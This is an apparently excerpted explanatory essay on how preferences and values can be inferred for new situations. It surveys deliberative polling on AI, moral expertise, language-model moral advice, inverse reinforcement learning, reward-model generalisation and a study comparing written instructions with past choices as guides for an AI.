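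The participants were few, fairly young and all from one university, and each went through the two stages of questioning at most once. The system also ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model would probably infer people's reasons more accurately, but it might also be better at persuading them to adopt new ones.

### A weekend of argument

Deliberative polls give people more time to reflect and a chance to discuss their disagreements with others. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. A representative sample of people answer a survey, read briefing materials with arguments on each side, discuss the issues in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the survey again.

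*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about how AI chatbots should behave, which Meta and Stanford University held over a weekend in October 2023. The participants were 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys but did not take part in the discussions. The researchers estimated the effect of deliberation by subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants'.

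They made this comparison for 36 survey items in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Most of the 30 were around half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants were 0.5 to 1.1 points less favourable than the control group to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. They were 0.5 to 1.0 points more favourable than the control group to the same practice when the user knows about it and can delete the history. This looks like a real gain in people's ability to distinguish between two policies that a hasty answer might have treated as the same.

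Other results are harder to interpret. In Germany, support for letting people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person hardly changed among those who deliberated, but it fell by 0.57 points in the control group, whose members had only filled in a survey twice. That fall is why deliberation seemed to raise support by 0.45 points. The participants may also have been unusually keen on the subject, since only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey.

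Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also worth noting, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but if both changed and unchanged opinions count as better considered, the poll can't show that deliberation ever fails. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) looks for a more specific sign of improvement in what people said during deliberative discussions. Groups tended to shift towards positions that members had supported aloud, and they shifted further when the speakers justified those positions well. Novel arguments had no such effect. The effect of good justification makes it less likely that people were only following the majority, although a well-justified argument can still have a false premise.

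Private reflection may produce some of the opinion change that would otherwise happen in discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on a policy with an AI's help before discussing it in a group. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.55 during it, compared with 0.24 and 0.70 in the control group. People in both groups ended about equally far from where they had started (0.73 and 0.79 points), so the reflection seems to have made people change their minds sooner without making them change more.

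More knowledge can also make people more willing to accept something unfamiliar. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll with a control group on the use of AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. Whether their judgments improved depends on whether they learned the facts that mattered, which we can't infer from the rise in support.

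In a more recent American poll, held in November 2025, 319 people discussed glasses with built-in AI, considering both the present and a world ten years from now where such glasses are common (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). After deliberation, opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record had risen from 55% to 73% for the present and from 60% to 71% for the future. People may have applied a value they would hold in any decade. Or they may have pictured the future as the present with more AI glasses, in which case we can learn little from their answers about how they would judge the actual future.

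During the forum, the share of participants with no opinion on whether the glasses should decide for themselves fell from 13% to 4%. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI, the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. So participants may have become more willing to give an opinion without understanding much better how the glasses would work. The lab compared participants with a control group only before the event, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

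The wish for control over AI also appears elsewhere. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, describes a 2024 poll of about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They preferred AI agents that let users choose what the agents remember and that report which tasks they have carried out. Similar answers from such different populations suggest that this preference doesn't depend on one country's briefing booklet or on how participants felt on one weekend.

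Running these events is expensive, and researchers have tried letting AI agents deliberate in people's place. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how they changed. Agents that debated each other did not consistently match the panel better than agents that reasoned alone.

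### What an expert is expert in

Suppose a new drug removes the need for sleep. A neurologist may be able to predict what ten years of it would do to a person's memory. Someone who took it in a trial can say what it is like to be awake at four every morning while the neighbours sleep. Whether employers may expect staff to take the drug depends partly on how much free time matters compared with income, and neither of them has any obvious authority on that. Governments can confuse these kinds of expertise when they ask a panel of doctors whether a new treatment is acceptable.

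The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held very different views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sometimes sense that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. People who pick individual shares rarely develop a comparable skill, because prices are too irregular.

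People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

The neurologist can partly meet these conditions when she makes predictions about the sleep drug. The drug is new, but brains are fairly regular, and memory tests will show within months whether her early forecasts were right. She meets the conditions much less well on the question about employers. If workers on the drug become lonely, anyone who predicted otherwise will learn they were wrong, but no event will show her that she gave too much weight to income. Her feedback is mostly other people's approval or disapproval, which teaches her to judge as they do. If the drug became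 normal and employers promoted the people who took it, those people might then approve of the practice, much as the doctor's patients kept confirming his hunches.

Practice can still help people judge new situations. A hospital ethicist who has sat with hundreds of families may have learned which decisions families come to regret, and a new case may resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often don't know the limits of their skill, and that feeling confident is poor evidence of being right. The ethicist might therefore feel just as sure about a case unlike any she has seen.

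### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. The judges must be able to enjoy both, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill used this test to argue that intellectual pleasures are better than bodily ones. Using it to compare life with and without sleep would mean asking people who have tried both.

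However, the drug may have changed its users. After five years, a user may have filled her nights with work and with friends who don't sleep either, and forgotten why anyone enjoys a lie-in. The former colostomy patients raised a similar problem, since they had lived both with and without a colostomy but still disagreed with current patients.

Mill admitted that many people who are enthusiastic about everything noble in their youth become lazy and selfish with age. He answered that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, often through lack of use, so their preference didn't count against those pleasures. That may be true of some people, but anyone can say the same about a judge they disagree with. An enthusiast for the sleepless life could claim that people who stopped taking the drug never learned to use the extra hours. To disqualify a judge fairly, we need evidence,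 independent of her verdict, that she has lost a capacity. For example, if a judge who takes the drug stops for a month and still gets no pleasure from sleeping, we have some reason to think she can no longer judge between the two lives.

Training can also change a judge's tastes. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. On average, people liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, but there were signs that people with wine training liked the expensive ones more. A trained taster may notice something real that a beginner misses and still give the beginner bad advice about what to drink tonight. She would be a better guide for somebody who plans to study wine for years and will probably end up with tastes like hers. How well she can judge for someone else therefore depends partly on whether that person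 will change in the same way she did. In the case of a life without sleep, perhaps nobody knows yet whether the person choosing would change in the same way as the judge.

### Testing the ethicists

Professional ethicists are obvious candidates for experts on values, if such experts exist. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral philosophers have some advantages over other people, including practice in reasoning, familiarity with moral concepts and time to think about moral questions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether these advantages make philosophers' judgments more reliable.

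*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments, using pairs of cases that philosophers know well. In one case, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by pulling a switch that diverts it towards a single victim. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. People who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order can't affect whether either act is wrong, so a reliable judge should ignore it. The study found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics and the general public. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

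Their later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a problem in which a disease threatens 600 lives. People tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 people when the question mentions lives saved. When the same outcome is described as 400 deaths, more of them choose to gamble on saving everyone. The wording affected philosophers as much as academics from other fields. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues did no better, and neither did those who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects.

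Philosophers may do somewhat better on other tests. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople.

These experiments mostly measure reactions to short puzzles. An ethicist might be no better at reacting to a case and still be useful to a hospital committee, because she can point out that two of its rules conflict or that it has forgotten the patient's children. This help probably contributes more to judging a new situation than her first reaction does, and the studies of order and framing provide little evidence about it. But they are a reason not to adopt a verdict on the sleep drug just because an ethicist reached it.

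### Moral advice from language models

People can now also ask a language model about an unfamiliar dilemma, and many seem to like the answers. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of ordinary humans, and people mostly rated the model's more highly.

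The ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. A model trained on people's approval would probably score well whether or not it judged well, as a persuasive speaker would. Advice also affects people who don't think they need it. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against. People who read one of these answers tended to move towards it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without it.

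In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave several language models from 2024 the same tests of consistency that researchers had given philosophers. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice on the same dilemma could reverse when the question asked about stopping a course of action instead of continuing it. Newer models may be more consistent, but readers who see only one answer can't tell. Someone who wants a model's opinion on the sleep drug could at least ask both whether employers should be allowed to expect it and whether they should be forbidden to, then check whether the two answers are consistent.

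## What can past choices show about situations never faced?

Ordinary people, ethicists and language models sometimes change their answer to a dilemma when somebody rewords it. Economists have often avoided this problem by studying what people do. If Ruth's past choices follow a stable ranking, an observer could in principle learn that ranking and apply it to a situation she has never faced, without asking her anything.

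### From purchases to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed using only consumers' purchases to work out what they want. Suppose books and cinema tickets cost £10 each, and Ruth spends £40 on three books and one film. She could have bought one book and three films for the same money, so she reveals a preference for the first basket. The next month, books fall to £8 and tickets rise to £12. If she spends £44 on one book and three films, her choices conflict, because the earlier basket would have cost only £36.

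Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if the choices in a finite record of purchases don't conflict, either directly or through a chain of several choices, some utility function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. Usually many other functions do too. The method assumes that her tastes stay the same and that the observer knows what else she could have bought. Someone who only sees her leave a shop with an orange can't tell what she turned down, if anything.

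Economists can still use past choices to study policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past records can't show directly what a low tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danes' car ownership and trading to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. Gillingham's team calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The model mostly had to recombine things already familiar to Danes, namely cars, prices and petrol.

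### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards, looking for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. In outline, an IRL system goes through these steps:

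1. It starts from a description of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action is likely to lead.
2. It guesses a reward function.
3. It works out how someone pursuing that reward would behave.
4. It compares this with what the person did and adjusts the guess until the two match.

People don't always take the same option, so most current methods assume that they take better options more often:

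P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect from option *a*, now and later, and the sum covers all her options. If a book is worth 1 to Ruth and a video is worth 2, she will choose the video about 73% of the time. An observer who sees how often she chooses each can work out that a video is worth 1 point more to her than a book. But he can't work out the values themselves, because she would choose the video just as often if they were 101 and 102.

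Rawat and Rust show that economists who study sequences of choices independently arrived at nearly the same equations as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A learned dislike of hills and traffic also applies to routes no driver has taken, where a system that only copied drivers would have nothing to copy.

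### Two rewards that fit every past choice

Nadia has always spent her free time on things that were both pleasant and shared with friends. One observer thinks she is after pleasure and another thinks she is after company. They score her options like this:

| Option | Reward for pleasure | Reward for company |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| Tax forms alone (refused) | 0 | 0 |
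| Beach trip with friends (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| Cleaning the flat alone (refused) | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasant evening with simulated friends (new) | 1 | 0 |
| Helping a friend move house in the rain (new) | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards explain every choice she has made. They disagree only when a company offers her pleasant simulated company on the evening her friend is moving house. (The table counts simulated friends as no company at all, which Nadia might dispute.)

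She could also care about both pleasure and company. If pleasure has a weight of *w* and company a weight of 1 − *w*, everything she chose still scores 1 and everything she refused still scores 0, whatever *w* is. But the simulated evening scores *w* and the house move scores 1 − *w*, so the prediction depends entirely on *w*, which her past choices don't determine. Seeing her choose more dinners with friends wouldn't help, because those dinners offer both pleasure and company. The observer would learn a good deal from seeing her visit a friend in hospital instead of going to the cinema alone, even once.

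An observer can have similar trouble separating what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even an observer who knows how altruistic each agent is may be unable to work out each agent's own reward, unless the observer sees the agents in several different groups.

Two reward functions can also fit the same behaviour but assign the reward at different moments. On Saturdays Ruth takes a bus to the library and reads. One reward function gives her 10 only for reading. Another gives her 10 for boarding the bus, 0 for reading and −10 for sitting idle in the library. Under both, going and reading totals 10, while going and sitting idle or staying at home totals 0, so we can't tell from her Saturdays which function is right. If the council then reroutes the bus to an empty car park, Ruth has no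 reason to board under the first function, but she still gets 10 for boarding under the second.

Ng and his colleagues described the general pattern in 1999. Starting from any reward *r*, one can build another that fits equally well:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′|s, a) − h(s)

Here *s* is a situation, *a* is an action and *s′* is a situation it might lead to. β discounts later rewards, and *h* can assign any number to each situation. In Ruth's case, β is 1, and *h* is 10 for the library and 0 everywhere else. Rawat and Rust stress that the two rewards produce the same behaviour only while actions have the same effects as before. Once P changes, as it did with the bus, the predictions from each can differ.

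*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a wide class of problems, that behaviour in one fixed environment leaves only this freedom and one other. We can also change the reward by any amount in situations the person never reaches without affecting how well it fits their behaviour. For example, someone who has never met de Font-Reaulx's scorpion behaves the same whether the reward for sharing a bedroom with it is −1,000 or 1,000.

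### Ways to narrow down the rewards

Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can recover someone's reward, up to a constant, by watching them act in two environments where actions lead to sufficiently different results. Watching Ruth after the council reroutes the bus would show which of the two rewards is wrong. This works only if she wants the same things in both environments, which is doubtful when the new one is something like parenthood.

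Other methods add assumptions. Economists often take the reward for one action in each situation as known, which determines the rewards for the other actions. If they get that reward wrong, their model can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after a change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method that favours sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. It would favour the reward for reading over the one for boarding the bus, because the reward for reading has fewer non-zero entries. It wouldn't help with Nadia, since pleasure and company are equally short explanations of her evenings.

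Some researchers try to learn less than the true reward. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, so an observer can make them without knowing which reward is the true one. For instance, both of Nadia's observers would predict that she will turn down an evening of ironing alone. Another limited goal is to find a reward that would lead players to respond to each other in approximately the same way as the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that even this can be impossible for an observer who sees the players follow just one pair of strategies.

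### When the person may be making a mistake

So far the observer has assumed that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Ruth says she wants to read but watches videos instead, so she may not be. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without that assumption. It describes a person as a pair of a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

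They allow the observer to know exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, including those she has never faced. Even then, several pairs fit Ruth's evenings:

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Favours videos | Line up another video |
| Anti-rational, always takes the worst option | The same reward with every sign reversed | Take the videos away |
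| Simply acts, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Gives in to whatever starts next | Favours books | Switch off autoplay |

The first three are versions of pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, and the last is what a friend of Ruth's might say. All four predict the same behaviour, so no further observation can distinguish between them. Rerouting a bus won't help either, because the observer already knows what she would do.

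Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. So even a perfect prediction of what someone would do in an unfamiliar situation doesn't show whether doing it would be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward for which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

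### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Ruth would do has a million lines. Any pair that fits her must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than that. The pair "do what this program does, and the reward is zero" adds only a few lines, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit her.

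The anti-rational pair is nearly as simple as the rational one, because it needs only two more minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity even to tell a reward from its opposite.

The pair that Ruth's friend has in mind is probably longer than these, because it has to include where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much he will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a shopper would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the description needs details that the behaviour doesn't supply.

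This last step is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is a single symbol, though they would have to know the right pair first.

### Assumptions that do help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which no observation could establish. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the formula for Ruth's books and videos. This rules out the anti-rational planner and the planner that simply acts. However, an observer who relies on it will also treat any regular mistake as a preference, and so would conclude that Ruth favours videos. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*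 (2022) states that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications.

Some researchers model particular biases, such as impatience or planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate them together with the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead describes a method that learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases in which the reward is already known. For example, one could pay Ruth to finish a dull task, see how often autoplay distracts her even then, and allow for the same weakness on other evenings. This works only if she makes similar mistakes in both settings, which is less certain the stranger the new situation is. Economists have also used known rewards to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances.

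It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house in poker, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds those two cards. These goals are opposites, but calculating the odds from the cards is a different process from studying Bob's manner. Telling these processes apart in a brain would require knowing which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires more assumptions.

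People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. For example, nobody would think that Ruth hates videos and chooses them to make her evenings as bad as possible. The practical difficulty is deciding between the first and last rows of the table, where sensible people disagree. An AI with a slightly wrong assumption about autoplay could predict her choices perfectly for years without any sign of its error.

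### A reward written for somewhere else

Designers who write a reward function by hand instead of inferring it from behaviour also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer called Alice whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

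Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants in the surroundings she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

Here w* stands for the weights Alice really places on each kind of terrain, and w̃ for the weights she wrote down. φ counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the test map when it follows w̃, and β measures how good a designer she is. The robot infers w* from w̃. Because the test map had no lava, φ is zero for lava, and Alice would have written the same weights whether she thought lava terrible, harmless or delightful. So the robot learns that she dislikes grass but stays uncertain about lava.

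The robot then samples several possible versions of w* and chooses the path with the best worst-case score among them. If the sampled values for a square of lava range from −5 to 5, a shortcut across two squares could score as low as −10, so the robot takes the long way round.

In simulations where about 5% of the new map was lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The advantage held even when no sensor reading identified lava. The task was harder when the robot first sorted terrain into the kinds it knew, because it could mistake lava for the target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, much as pleasure and company did for Nadia. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. By the same rule, an assistant unsure about Nadia would suggest a pleasant evening with real friends.

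The method can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be key. The robot's caution also depends on what it compares each path with. If it compares every path with its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. The experiments used a simulated designer and simple rewards that add up weighted features, so they don't show how well the method would interpret a real person's instructions.

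### Learned reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Developers train chatbots with *reward models*, neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They fit a reward model to many human comparisons, then train the chatbot to write answers that the model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even when users keep asking the same kinds of question, this training may lead the chatbot to write answers that were rare in the original comparisons, where the reward model had little data to learn from. If people usually preferred longer answers, for example, the reward model may give answers higher scores just for being long. Testing its accuracy on comparisons not used in training may not reveal this, and a reward model with high average accuracy can still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

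*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly. It cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost almost a third of its advantage over chance. But a familiar answer with odd words is very different from an outcome nobody has considered, so this experiment mainly shows how easily a reward model fails.

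Researchers have found ways to reduce such failures. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a way to find answers that a reward model scores wrongly. Adding a small share of them, about 5%, to the model's training made it more robust to altered answers. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard reward model did very badly on a test designed to expose reliance on superficial patterns, while one that learned from a larger language model did much better. But these tests all depend on people already knowing which answer is better, and nobody knows that for an outcome on which the raters have no opinion.

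Robots that learn from people have the same weakness. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward can give arbitrary values to situations missing from its training, as Alice's reward function did with lava. It proposes tying the reward to what the person is trying to achieve, rather than to whatever happened to accompany success during training. For Nadia, that would mean finding out whether she went to the dinners for the pleasure or for the friends.

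## Should an AI go by what people say or by what they choose?

The simplest way to find out whether Nadia goes to dinners for the pleasure or for the friends is to ask her. But she may not know, and people's behaviour often contradicts their answers, as Ruth's does about reading. An assistant that plans Ruth's evenings has to decide how much to trust her words and how much her habits.

### The case for each source

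Choosing one thing means giving up another. Anyone can claim to love opera, but someone who pays £600 for a season ticket gives up whatever else the money would have bought. Choices can also show preferences that people can't put into words. A man may walk the long way home every day because he likes one street, without being able to say what he likes about it. Trying to explain a preference can even distort it, as seems to have happened with Wilson's students, who were less happy with their posters after writing down reasons.

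But a choice may come from temptation, habit or error. People keep paying for gyms they never visit, and the man who reached for the glass of bleach thought it was water. Past choices are also evidence only about the options people were offered. Several wants can usually explain the same choices, as with Nadia's dinners.

Statements can cover situations in which a person has never had to choose. A woman who has never been seriously ill can write that she doesn't want a ventilator to keep her alive if she will never wake up. Her doctors could not have learned this from anything she had bought or done. She can also explain why, which helps them with cases she didn't foresee. However, people risk little by saying something, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded, or they may form a view only when somebody asks.

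### What people say they would pay

Economists can measure one of these weaknesses, *hypothetical bias*, which is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they really pay. To find out what a person would really pay, an experimenter can ask her to name the highest price she would accept and then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the product at the drawn price. She has good reason to be honest, because naming a low price can't make the product cheaper and might stop her from getting something she wanted.

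Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that the amounts people said they would pay were on average 21% higher than real payments. At that rate, someone who would pay £10 for a book would say about £12. Other reviews found larger gaps. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found across 159 comparisons that stated payments averaged 3.2 times the real ones, or 1.79 times when they pooled the results statistically. Individual comparisons ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. In many of these studies, the hypothetical and real surveys also differed in other ways, so the need to pay may not explain the whole gap. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that stated payments were twice the real ones.

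Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people's overstatement was greater for more valuable products and for specialty goods, the kind people search hardest for. An AI comparing a cheap, familiar holiday with an expensive, unusual one might therefore rank them wrongly, though it could still learn the order if everyone overstated everything by the same 21%. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that familiarity with the task helps to explain the size of the bias, so a correction calculated from chocolate bars may not work for something nobody has bought before.

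Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that measuring a real payment also requires a finished product. Nobody can yet sell Ruth the overnight memory of a novel, so an AI could ask what she would pay for it but could not check her answer against a real purchase.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared whether an AI does better with a person's instructions or with a record of the person's choices. In their example, a traveller tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The AI may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

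The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, each chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. While they could still see those choices, they wrote an instruction telling an AI how to choose for them. Later they chose between lotteries in 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the AI. One lottery that either the participant or the AI had picked determined a cash bonus, so people had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

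Ellis and Huang then gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each participant's first 13 choices. Another copy received only the written instruction. Both predicted the 13 later choices, and the researchers also tried several other sources of information:

| Information about the participant | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
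| The participant's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, in a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a lottery in 13. An AI given only two of the 13 choices did as well as one given the written instructions if the two came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard decision theory. It did less well with two easy choices, presumably because nearly everyone makes those the same way.

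The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves. They were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the ones participants wrote. Ellis and Huang conclude that text can convey what an AI needs to know about a person's attitude to risk, but that people have trouble writing such text.

For people whose choices departed from standard decision theory, predictions based on their choices were more accurate than predictions based on their instructions. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Dividing both chances in the first pair by four produces the second pair, so the theory requires her to favour the same prize in each. The experiment gave people four opportunities to break rules like this one. With each violation, predictions from a participant's instruction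 were 4.1 points less accurate, and predictions from her choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Among people who never broke a rule, the two sources worked about equally well. Perhaps people with more complicated attitudes to risk find them harder to describe.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked participants to decide which source the AI should use. Among those for whom one source was better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the source they expected to work at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

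The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also gave each model both sources. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this difference, but they didn't test it. Someone who gives an assistant both her history and her instructions may therefore get different decisions depending on which company's model she uses, without being asked which source should take priority.

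### When the yardstick is another choice

Ellis and Huang scored the AI by whether it picked what the person went on to pick. This is a sensible measure of prediction, but an AI can score badly on it by following a good instruction. Suppose a participant knows that she tends to grab the safe option and later regrets it. She writes, "Take the higher average payment unless I could end up with nothing." Then she sees the new lotteries and grabs the safe option again. The AI that saw her earlier choices predicts this, while the AI that follows her instruction is marked wrong even though it did what she asked.

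This kind of instruction was reasonable because the bonus depended on how the AI's lottery turned out, not on whether the AI imitated the participant. Claude's own instructions don't rule out that participants gave such instructions either, because Claude wrote its instructions from people's choices and would have reproduced any habit that a participant was trying to correct.

Self-correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, the AI given people's choices was right 99% of the time and the AI given their instructions 95%. Few people would deliberately tell an AI to take a plainly worse lottery, so some instructions must have been unclear. But the experiment can't show how much of the overall gap comes from unclear instructions and how much from people wanting the AI to choose better than they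 do.

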